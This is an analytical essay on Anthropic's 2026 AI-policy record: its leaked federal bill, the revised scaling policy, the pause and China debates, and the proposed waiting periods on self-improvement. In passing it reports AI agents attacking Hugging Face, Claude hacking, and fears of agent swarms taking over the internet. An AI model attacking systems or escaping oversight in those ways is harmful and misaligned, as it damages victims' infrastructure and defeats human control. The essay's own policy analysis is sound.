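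In his December reply on X, Amodei admitted that the draft had been too broad on preemption. "I didn't actually read it myself," he wrote, and said this was his fault. The admission makes it less likely that he was deliberately asking for one thing in public and another in private. But it raises a question about his priorities, because by his own account he had spent several weeks rereading SB 1047 and drafting alternatives to it, yet he did not read a 37-page bill that his company had put before Congress to regulate the technology he says could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's spokesperson had defended the draft's policies as "sensible" when the leak appeared, before the criticism began.

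### Fear of the government

Hashim's explanation was more sympathetic than his verdict. He read the bill as the work of a company trying to protect itself after a "capricious executive branch" had targeted it. Mowshowitz wrote, less kindly, that Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than it feared the government's inability to enforce rules against everyone.

Anthropic had good reasons to be afraid. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk to national security after a contract dispute. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that the label was retaliation for the company's public criticism and did not rest on a credible threat (Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*). On September 25, however, a divided appeals court in Washington found that the Pentagon was justified in excluding Claude from its supply chain (Law360's *DC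 Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). The draft's last edit came four days later. Anthropic then asked the appeals court to reconsider, warning that the decision exposed American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The June order against Fable had also interfered with the company's relationship with its customers, over a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor.

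The bill's text is better evidence than the dates, which prove little because 37 pages of legislation take more than four days to write. The bill provides for a court that owes the department no deference, a duty to consider harm to the developer and a ban on suspensions by other officials. One would expect a company that had been through that year to want these protections. They are also consistent with Amodei's warnings about AI. His January essay lists governments seizing power among the gravest dangers, and an administration that could switch off any model at will could threaten to do so to make a company drop its limits on military or police use.

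This could explain why the draft lacks standards and licences, since a hostile department might write rules aimed at one company or license only friendly evaluators. It does not explain why the draft overrides state law. California and New York had not retaliated against Anthropic, and a state's power to suspend a dangerous model would be a useful check if the federal government were protecting a favoured company.

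Other ways to restrain an abusive official would sacrifice less safety. The June framework listed several, including equal treatment of models with the same capabilities, fast judicial review and provisional orders that lapse unless a court upholds them. A law could let the department suspend a model for ten days on an evaluator's finding. An official could still misuse those ten days, but the department would then have to prove its case to a judge.

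Wrongly suspending a model would do far less harm than failing to prevent a catastrophic attack. The June order kept Fable off the market for 18 days. At the $65 billion a year that Anthropic was then earning, a wrongful suspension of that length would cost at most about $3.2 billion, even if every customer stopped paying. A pathogen that killed one million people would do $10 trillion of harm at $10 million a life. A suspension would therefore be worth its cost if it had even a 1 in 3,000 chance of preventing such an attack. This calculation leaves out the damage that political threats could do, which Anthropic has most reason to fear and nobody can estimate in dollars. But that damage is a much stronger argument for quick and independent review than for requiring an imminent attack before anyone can act.

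If Cimino is right that the draft leaves export controls alone, it would not even have protected Anthropic from a repeat of June. A hostile administration could still have used the export rules without published standards or an evaluator's finding. Under the draft, a conscientious Commerce Department would seldom have been able to meet the required test, and the court would have owed it no deference.

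## Slowing down and pausing, 2023 to December 2026

Neither Anthropic's June framework nor its draft bill would have let the government stop a company from training a more powerful model. Campaigners had been asking for governments to have that power since March 2023. About a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter calling on every AI laboratory to stop training anything more powerful for at least six months. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who testified beside Amodei that July. They wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, and they wanted governments to impose one if the companies did not agree quickly, but no leading developer paused.

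In his September 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that the idea "made little sense back then" because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. He argued that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception, cheating or hacking, so studying them to learn how to align stronger systems would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He called current models, which misbehave in ways researchers can examine, an "almost endless gold mine of insight".

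This is a good argument about alignment research. A company that can delay only once, for six months, will learn more if it waits until its models resemble the dangerous ones. But the letter proposed other uses for the time, including shared safety protocols and new regulators, and neither required more capable models. Safety tests were also slow to build, as Anthropic complained that June, so there was useful work to do during a pause.

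By Amodei's own account, the objection also no longer applies, since there is now plenty to learn from a delay. His case against a pause in 2026 rests mainly on what rivals would do.

### The promise to stop, and what replaced it

Six months after the letter, Anthropic published its first responsible scaling policy, which matched each level of capability with a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the company would need stronger defences against misuse and theft. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

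When the company revised the policy in October 2024, its announcement, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, reaffirmed a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The commitment went further than any law Anthropic supported in 2024 or 2025, because it covered training as well as release. It also had some influence, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months, and GovAI counts 11 companies that have now done so.

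Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry-wide measures are the ones that would keep catastrophic risk "reliably low", and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The difference is largest for the most capable systems, which could do the work of large, top-level research teams. Anthropic's working threshold for this level is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. It recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that such models would not significantly help even users backed by powerful states cause a catastrophe, and are unlikely to cause one themselves. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research,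 complete logs of its AI development, systematic alignment tests and published reports. It says it cannot guarantee the safety of AI this advanced on its own.

Anthropic kept a conditional form of the old promise, under which it will follow the industry-wide recommendations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. It also committed to publishing risk reports every three to six months. But a company that fails to make its case for safety no longer has to stop if its rivals are still going. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic abandoned commitments including one not to move ahead when doing so would be dangerous.

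Whether this broke a promise depends on how one reads the earlier versions. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change inside the company, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers made none. He conceded that people could easily have thought the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". Readers of the LessWrong copy disagreed over an earlier text on such commitments, which promised to delay development "if needed". One thought it would be odd to assume an unstated exception for cases where rivals did not also delay. The fine print allowed Anthropic to withdraw commitments, but the October 2024 announcement did not include that qualification, and people who relied on it were not being careless.

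### Why one company will not stop alone

Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one stopped to work on safety while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that stopped could no longer do safety research at the frontier. The company wrote that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

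Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement of the new version. It had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. An extensive laboratory trial took so long that more powerful models were available by the time it finished. Meanwhile, the federal government had shifted its priorities towards competitiveness and growth. Some future safeguards might also be impossible for any single company to implement alone. RAND has called its highest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible" without help from national security agencies.

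These are real difficulties, and the argument about rivals may well be correct, though it assumes that Anthropic's absence would not slow the others much and that its presence makes them safer. But anyone who accepts that argument as a reason against a voluntary promise should want a law that binds every company. A company in this position would rather everybody stopped than nobody, and would rather nobody stopped than stop alone. A government can make everybody stop, which the company cannot do by itself.

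Anthropic drew part of this conclusion itself. The new policy says its industry-wide recommendations would probably work best if third parties governed all relevant frontier developers, decided which ones had to argue that their systems were safe, and judged whether the arguments were adequate. That is close to licensing, yet Anthropic's June framework required no such judgment before a release. Amodei did not propose a legal power to block training until November 30, nine months after the company had withdrawn its own promise.

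### The September essay

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace automated AI research. They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together did not exist.

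Amodei borrowed their phrase for *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September. He had changed his mind for two reasons. AI systems were helping to build their successors, and he feared that the recent acceleration this caused could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face, and he thought a more capable swarm could repeat the attack on a catastrophic scale. Less severe incidents had occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic, and he urged every frontier company to behave as if its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

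Under his plan, outsiders would confirm that companies had taken enough time to align and safeguard each model. He thought that if this gave researchers "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, and they used the time well, it could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees.
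2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, taking seriously the problem of checking compliance.

Anthropic committed to the embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals. Their job is to check that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help judge the alignment of its models. Because they can examine the training process as well as the finished models, they can see things that the six-monthly reviews in Anthropic's June framework might miss. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place inside banks. In October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff this kind of access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

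Any limit on training or internal research needs embedded evaluators or something like them, because otherwise nobody outside a company can tell whether it is keeping to the limit. But evaluators can only observe and report. A bank supervisor reports to an authority that can fine or close the bank, and no American authority has comparable power over an AI developer.

The second step depends on government for a different reason. Amodei wrote that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging". The obvious obstacle is competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Even if every chief executive in the industry wanted to slow down, they might need a law, or at least official permission, to do it together.

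### The five principles of November

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* appeared on November 30. In it, Amodei reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and that a White House accord on superintelligence had recommended similar steps for the whole industry. He then outlined a federal law with five elements. The forecaster Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes much of the detail:

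1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would have to test frontier models.
3. Every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. The law would pace the frontier as a whole. Amodei favours blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

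The government could block "internal frontier training/deployments" as well as commercial releases if they posed an unacceptable risk to the public. It would have to follow a well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary or secret decisions.

This outline corrects several faults critics found in the company's October draft. Amodei now wanted licensed testers, power to block training, and a federal law that would be "primarily" a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. The outline also does much more about automated AI research than the June framework did. But it only sets out principles, and Anthropic's last attempt to turn principles into a bill went badly. Nobody can yet say how a court would apply the phrase "unacceptable risk".

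Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress and argues for a pause. The project supports Amodei's first three principles and the power to block, although it expects officials to make disputed judgments while the science of measuring risk is so weak. It disagrees with him about how to pace frontier AI development, and thinks the government should limit how much computing power companies use for AI research.

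### The waiting period

Amodei bases his proposal for the speed limit on the observation that recursive self-improvement comes in degrees. AI companies have used models for years to write data-filtering code and to make the mathematics on their chips run faster. Full recursive self-improvement, at the other extreme, would involve no humans. Amodei thinks that AI cannot yet do this but may soon be able to, and that any company that let it happen would be acting dangerously.

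To separate the two, Amodei proposes a legal waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of later ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. He compares the wait to a control rod, which operators lower into a nuclear reactor to slow the chain reaction.

Anthropic will try a shorter version on its own. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving the capabilities of future ones. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) called the offer lame in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had earlier compared Amodei's proposal to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After reading the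 new essay, he decided that 85 was more accurate than 50. He calculated that if six more generations of Claude separate us from an AI that nobody can stop, and no progress happens during the waits, they would delay that AI by 84 days in total.

Even that is generous, according to the AI Futures Project. The project models when AI will reach particular levels of ability with and without a given measure, and takes the median difference across a wide range of assumptions. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

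| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The effect is modest because research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. In estimating the effect of the longer wait, Lifland also generously assumes that it applies from January 2027 and to every small improvement in a model. The two sets of estimates agree well, but both come from the same model and would share its errors.

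Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two. A 60-day wait gives a third of a year of delay, or about 2.1 days for each day of waiting. At that rate, a company would have to wait 174 days to gain one year. The real figure would probably be higher, because the estimates show smaller returns from longer waits (a 14-day wait gives 2.6 days of delay per day). So the power to lengthen the wait matters more than its initial length, and a law that fixed it at 60 to 90 days would fall well short of Amodei's aim.

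### The training delay

Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next frontier model. The Chinese technology site DoNews (2026) reported that the start had moved from November to January 2027. The delay of at least six weeks is mainly meant to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision and that the company would wait longer if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company also moved more than 100 staff from core research and development to safety, alignment and monitoring, and fixed over 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems.

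In the AI Futures Project's model, the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The delay holds up one large training run, but the company's other research, which is most of the work that leads to stronger AI, continues. On these figures, each week of delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by less than half a day.

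Both assessments could be right, since Amodei was describing what Anthropic gave up and Lifland how much time the world gained. A company can give up six weeks of a narrow lead and barely change when anyone reaches a dangerous capability. This is consistent with the collective argument in the responsible scaling policy, and is some evidence that Anthropic was right that acting alone has little effect. It also suggests that a law requiring every company to postpone its next training run would do little unless it also covered research.

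The delay might also prevent the theft of the new model's weights, and six weeks of alignment work might prevent a serious fault. Neither benefit would appear in a forecast of when capabilities arrive. Nobody outside the company can yet check whether the delay had these benefits, although METR's embedded staff may eventually be able to.

### The position in December 2026

On social media on the evening of December 6, Amodei restated his view of a pause. According to DoNews, he said that neither Anthropic nor the American AI industry should pause unilaterally. He would support a pause that was truly global and verifiable. He thought such an agreement very unlikely, and even less likely to last, but said that people should still try for one. He considered a global slowdown, brought about by many parties, the more realistic aim.

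In *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, Betz (2026) summarised the CEO's condition for a pause as a verifiable global freeze that includes China. A Reuters report in the Express Tribune, *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), added that he foresees a worldwide slowdown as the democracies and China each limit development.

A week earlier Amodei had called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and it can be built safely. Only the first would no longer apply if China stopped too, and he would accept a pause in that case. His decisive reason for opposing an American pause is therefore that China might build AI first.

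### The China argument

Set out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. If the United States stopped, Chinese developers would continue and would eventually build powerful AI first.
2. Powerful AI in the hands of an authoritarian state would itself be a catastrophe.
3. China is unlikely to agree to stop, and outsiders would struggle to check that it had.
4. With careful work, American companies can make AI safe in the time that their lead allows.

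Amodei concludes that the United States should slow down within its lead but not stop.

If the United States paused for long enough, China would overtake it, but a pause shorter than the American lead would leave the United States ahead. Amodei accepts much of this. Mowshowitz reports that he wrote in November that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways of slowing China. Amodei backed the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, which would tighten controls on advanced chips. Mowshowitz agreed with all of it. The longer such controls keep China behind, the more time American companies can spend on safety, so this part of the argument supports a compulsory domestic slowdown as much as it opposes a permanent stop.

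It also gives Anthropic no reason to stay ahead of other American companies. Amodei's reason for staying ahead of them is the race to the top, which he says works better from first place, although being ahead also speeds up the field. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the tactic but says Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, and pulling others along in both races. He considers Anthropic's safety standard still badly inadequate, and notes that Amodei concedes the strategy also works from second place.

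Few critics dispute that a dictatorship with powerful AI would be terrible, but they object to treating an American victory as the safe alternative. They argue that an AI nobody can control is as dangerous if it is built in San Francisco as in Beijing. Vitalik Buterin (2026), who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, similarly criticizes a plan in which the careful companies accelerate, gain a lead and use it to work on safety. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, he says this sounds wiser than an openly nationalist race but amounts in practice to the same thing. Amodei denies that this is his plan, and says the race to the top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. The pseudonymous CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, thinks it is the plan, judging by Anthropic's actions, and doubts that the company will have even a month's lead.

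Buterin was replying to Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and had criticised a demand known as SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, points out that Alexander still supports a global pause, so the practical disagreement is smaller than it looks. Häggström holds the stricter view that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay or avoid it, whatever competitors do. That principle is hard to accept if stopping alone would leave the outcome just as bad, and whether it would is the point in dispute.

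### Could a pause bring China in?

Amodei mostly takes China's refusal as given and plans around it. Lifland and his colleagues think American behaviour could change it. They would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

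Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes something similar for a single company. It would announce that it had stopped its frontier training runs, define the pause to suit its own teams, and move staff to alignment and products. If nobody followed, it would resume training. Irving thinks this may be easier than promising to pause once others do, because that promise would require the company to judge later, on ambiguous evidence, whether its rivals had really stopped.

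The option of resuming changes the calculation a good deal. Take some invented figures. Suppose that carrying on means a 20% chance of catastrophe, that a pause China joins would cut this to 5%, and that an indefinite American pause China ignored would raise it to 40%. The pause then reduces the risk only if the chance *p* that China joins satisfies

0.05*p* + 0.40(1 − *p*) < 0.20

which requires *p* to be above 57%. Amodei thinks a global pause very unlikely, so on these figures he is right to refuse. Now suppose that the United States would resume after a few months if China did not follow, having lost a little of its lead, so that failure raises the risk only to 22%. The pause is then worthwhile if *p* is above about 12%.

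Amodei has given no probability, and "very unlikely" could mean 2% or 15%. The example also leaves out that a government might find it politically hard to resume after pausing. Still, his statement about a unilateral pause does not distinguish a temporary pause from a lasting one, and justifying a temporary one takes far less optimism about China.

### How long is needed?

The deepest disagreement is about whether the American lead is long enough to make AI safe. Amodei speaks of an extra year or two. Lifland's group doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI helping with the research. It thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead is nowhere near that long, so the group thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary. On this view, pessimism about alignment makes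 China's participation more important and refusing to move first more dangerous.

Amodei does say that if Anthropic came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". This is hard to reconcile with the responsible scaling policy. The company's reason for not stopping alone was that the least careful developers would then set the pace. That would be true whatever Anthropic believed about safety. Either that reason has limits the company has not explained, or the promise in the essay is weaker than it sounds.

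In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) argues that a company that builds a dangerous technology because it expects to do so more safely than others must also do everything in its power to change the circumstances that force that choice. He does not claim to know whether building the technology for that reason is permissible. Applied to China, his argument would mean that Anthropic should work for an agreement with as much energy as it puts into staying ahead.

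Some of that work could begin before any agreement. Inspectors would need tools to tell whether a distant data centre was training a frontier model, and the 1,386 employees who signed the July statement asked Washington to help develop them. Amodei applauded the hotline that the White House has set up with China for reporting AI incidents. DoNews reports that he also backed the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, in his effort to create a global system of AI safety oversight, saying that no company or country could do the work alone. Burnham hopes to win agreement while Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, when Amodei thinks powerful AI could arrive.

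## Asking for what can pass or for what is needed

Anthropic's critics and defenders disagree about particular laws partly because they disagree about how a company gets a good law passed. The defenders think Anthropic should ask for what lawmakers will accept and build on that. The critics think a company that fears a catastrophe should ask for whatever would prevent one, even if lawmakers reject it, because they judge how serious a danger is partly by how much the company asks for.

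### The case for modest requests

Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy the race to the top, and lobbying is only one part of it. His November 2026 essay describes how it is meant to work. Other companies adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes. They also copy the practices that attract the best recruits, and sometimes those that impress customers or the media. Public analyses of risk help society oversee the industry, and Anthropic argues for suitable laws. Amodei compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand, because it comes from many separate decisions that nobody directs. He believes a company run this way makes the total risk lower than if it had never existed.

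Nobody can observe an AI industry without Anthropic, so that last claim is hard to test. There is some evidence for the copying. CA23, whose essay attacks the company's strategy, accepts that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. But companies can drop a copied practice when it becomes expensive, and Anthropic itself withdrew its promise to stop alone because rivals might not stop too. A law would still bind them then. The race to the top therefore makes the company's legislative requests more important.

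The second argument for moderation is about access to policymakers in Washington. Hashim describes Anthropic's long-standing theory that leading in AI earns it this access, which it can use to press for laws adequate to the danger. CA23 also lists commercial success among the strategy's real advantages because it brings influence over policy. Events in the spring of 2026 support this argument. Officials changed their minds after an Anthropic model found flaws in every major operating system, whereas a campaign group could only have warned that AI would soon do so.

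Amodei also wants to keep the trust of people who doubt the danger. His rule, quoted in Lawfare, is to "intervene as surgically as possible", and he points out that SB 53 and the RAISE Act exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Lobbyists who ask for little can tell sceptical lawmakers that the costs will be small if the danger turns out to be imaginary.

This has won Anthropic less goodwill than one might expect. Startups dispute that the revenue thresholds protect them from extra compliance work. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), a post on the blog of the conservative magazine National Review, reported a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic for Amodei's latest proposals. From the left, *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (Merchant, 2026) accused the company of regulatory capture, in effect of trying to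 write its own laws.

The remaining argument is that small laws prepare the way for larger ones. The record is mixed, since Illinois added audits to the California model while New York used the same model to weaken a stronger bill.

### What a modest request tells lawmakers

Nate Soares made the opposing case in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He had advised the people drafting SB 1047, some of them his friends, to say plainly that AI threatens human extinction and to ask for rules with strong enforcement. After the veto, one of these friends concluded that the advice had been wrong, because a slightly milder bill might have become law.

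Soares drew the opposite lesson from the same events. Senator Ted Cruz had attacked AI regulation as a handicap in the race with China, and J.D. Vance, now the vice president, as a gift to established technology companies. Neither was responding to a warning about extinction. Soares thinks the drafters gave them no reason to, because people who expected everyone to die would not ask for annual reports. He believes listeners notice the mismatch and find it "fishy".

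His description of the bill is ungenerous, since SB 1047 also banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models. The veto is therefore poor evidence of how timid bills fare. Soares admits that he and his friend each took the evidence to support what they already believed, so it could not settle their disagreement.

He thought the reception of his own book was better evidence. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky gave it a blunt title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and sought endorsements before publication. Of the seven national security professionals they approached, five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said there was no time. The friend who had helped to draft SB 1047 said the endorsements were "slightly breaking" their view of what Washington would tolerate, but added that success in 2025 did not prove the same approach would have worked in 2023.

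Politicians' response matters more to a lobbyist. Most elected officials declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised the book privately would not endorse it in public, so blunt warnings can evidently persuade legislators without gaining their votes.

Soares's argument only partly fits Anthropic, because its leaders do not hide the danger. Amodei has said on stage that there is a 25% chance things go really badly. But his speeches do not match the legal texts his company supports. A legislator who receives both has good reason to give the text more weight, because the company would have to comply with it.

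A rough calculation shows when this matters. Suppose a weak law would cut the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point and a strong law by five. If Anthropic asks for the weak law, that law has a 60% chance of passing and the strong one a 5% chance. If it asks for the strong law, the strong one has a 15% chance, and there is a 30% chance that Congress settles for the weak one. The expected reductions in risk are

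Weak request: 0.60 × 1 + 0.05 × 5 = 0.85 points

Strong request: 0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 5 = 1.05 points

The strong request does better, even though it is more likely to end with no law (55% against 35%). This result depends on how much Anthropic's support raises the strong law's chance of passing. If the company could raise that chance only from 5% to 7%, the strong request would be worth 0.65 points and the modest request would be the better choice.

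Anthropic's defenders say it has unusual influence because it builds frontier models, and also that stronger laws were out of reach whatever it did. The more influence it has, the harder the second claim is to believe.

The result can reverse again if passing a weak law makes a strong one more likely later. In the first example, the modest request comes out ahead if passing the weak law raises the chance of passing the strong one later by more than about 17 percentage points. But the strong law must come before the danger does, so someone who expects the danger soon should count on this less.

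Anthropic's choice also affects what other groups can get. On September 16, 2026, a coalition sent Senate leaders a letter, which ARI published, setting out what it called the "minimum threshold" for a federal law. The government rather than the companies would set binding safety standards, independent audits would be compulsory, and states would remain free to go further than Congress. The signatories included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies, so the demands had support beyond the fringe.

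Thirteen days later, somebody at Anthropic made the last edits to a draft bill that set no safety standards, let evaluators certify themselves, and overrode state laws. Legislators who saw both documents could reasonably have concluded that the coalition was asking for too much, because even the company best known for caution wanted less. Hashim feared that after passing a weak federal law, Congress might no longer be willing to act.

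### Whether to work for change from inside

Yoshua Bengio, who testified beside Amodei in 2023, has lost patience with the whole approach. In an open letter on October 8, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) addressed the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He argued that safety teams were not slowing the race enough, and that their work sometimes conflicted with their employers' main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

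Bengio was equally hard on the chief executives. A week earlier he had briefed the United Nations Security Council on the summer's AI incidents, and Amodei and Sam Altman had given speeches very similar to his. He wrote that their actions were not those "of leaders who truly believe they have a choice". He did not expect sufficient regulation in time, "even while the companies ask for it". He also rejected the argument that each company must win because only it would use the technology morally.

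Bengio quoted Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic a few weeks before. Coxon told Time that colleagues stayed at the company because of a kind of fatalism. They had accepted that the race was happening and tried to do their own work as safely as possible, even if they saw a decent chance of things spiralling out of control.

In the letter, Bengio also recruits for LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. His role there gives him an interest in the advice, though he has followed it himself. He conceded that there are good reasons to stay, mainly that staff have far more information and resources than the public does, and said he was not judging them.

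Staff who stay can also influence what their company asks for. The clearest example is the employees' July statement on pacing, which gave Amodei the title and theme of his September essay. If the most worried employees had already left, there might have been nobody to sign it. Those who leave can speak more freely, as Coxon did, so each company probably needs some people to stay and some to leave.

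Holden Karnofsky, who argued inside Anthropic for dropping its promise to stop even if other companies did not, gave a different reason for joining the work in an interview with Robert Wiblin of the careers group 80,000 Hours. Safety work used to be mainly theory and persuading other people to care, but Karnofsky says this has reversed, and that "whatever your skills are, there is probably a way to use them". This addresses doubts about whether there is useful work to do, but not Bengio's complaint that the work may help the companies go faster.

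The longest critiques of Anthropic's lobbying have appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong. One Forum critique argues that the company tried to soften rules in the European Union, California and New York while presenting itself as a supporter of oversight, and asks why it so often opposed the kind of regulation that would slow everyone. The pattern is real in the two American cases, though "soften" covers two different approaches. Anthropic negotiated openly over California's SB 1047, while Clark criticized New York's RAISE Act without offering support.

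Some outside defenders reply that a business in a badly regulated industry achieves little by ruining itself and does the most good by lobbying for better rules. This is a sensible defence of Anthropic's commercial conduct, but it means the company should be judged by its lobbying.

Other commenters suggest that Anthropic's leaders worry much less than the critics do about AI systems that turn against their makers. If so, the company's requests on loss of control were weak because its leaders saw less need for strong ones, not as a tactic or out of hypocrisy. This explanation is somewhat plausible for 2024 and 2025. It doesn't fit well for biological weapons, which Amodei had been warning Congress about since 2023, or for any kind of danger after September 2026, when he wrote that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet.

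### Calvin's list and Amodei's

In October 2026 the two sides turned from arguing about theory to comparing records. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described Anthropic, "long seen as the safety-promoting frontier lab", as on the defensive over its leaked bill. Nathan Calvin, unsatisfied with the company's explanation, asked what kind of company Anthropic really was and listed nine things it had done in the past year. Amodei replied at length on X, and Mowshowitz reproduced both the list and the reply.

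| Calvin's complaint | Amodei's answer | Bearing on policy |
|---|---|---|
| A team to design its own chips | Ordinary business | None |
| Deals for $500 billion of computing | Ordinary business | None |
| Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks | Ordinary business | Indirect: Amodei now wants legal limits on AI that builds its successors |
| Very large spending on computing to speed up AI research | Ordinary business | Indirect, for the same reason |
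| A new responsible scaling policy without the promise to stop alone | Necessary flexibility | Indirect: no law replaced the promise |
| A weaker compliance framework, with nothing binding on models in internal use | Necessary flexibility | Direct: California can enforce only this document |
| A letter telling Congress that a "misconfiguration" explained Claude's hacking | Could have been handled better | Direct |
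| A comment that "you can't do safety from second place" | Could have been handled better | Indirect |
| The draft federal bill | Could have been handled better | Direct |

Amodei took responsibility for the last three items but suggested that a company that never made such mistakes would be too cautious. Calvin acknowledged in his list that the bill contained some good provisions.

Amodei also noted that the first four items were older than his call to pace the frontier. This excuse gets weaker every month, and it fits the third and fourth items poorly. He says the industry is automating its own research too fast, so he cannot treat his own company's share of that automation as routine for long. In November he began to limit it with the 14-day wait before new models work on capabilities research.

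He answered with nine items of his own:

- Anthropic played a key role in passing SB 53, when supporting regulation was politically dangerous.
- It put strict biological safeguards on its models.
- It delayed the general release of a Mythos-class model.
- He published his June essay calling for power to block releases.
- It clashed with the Pentagon.
- It supported export controls, which according to Mowshowitz OpenAI was ceasing to do.
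- It refused to sell to companies based in China.
- It published long reports on its models.
- It planned to give 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund.

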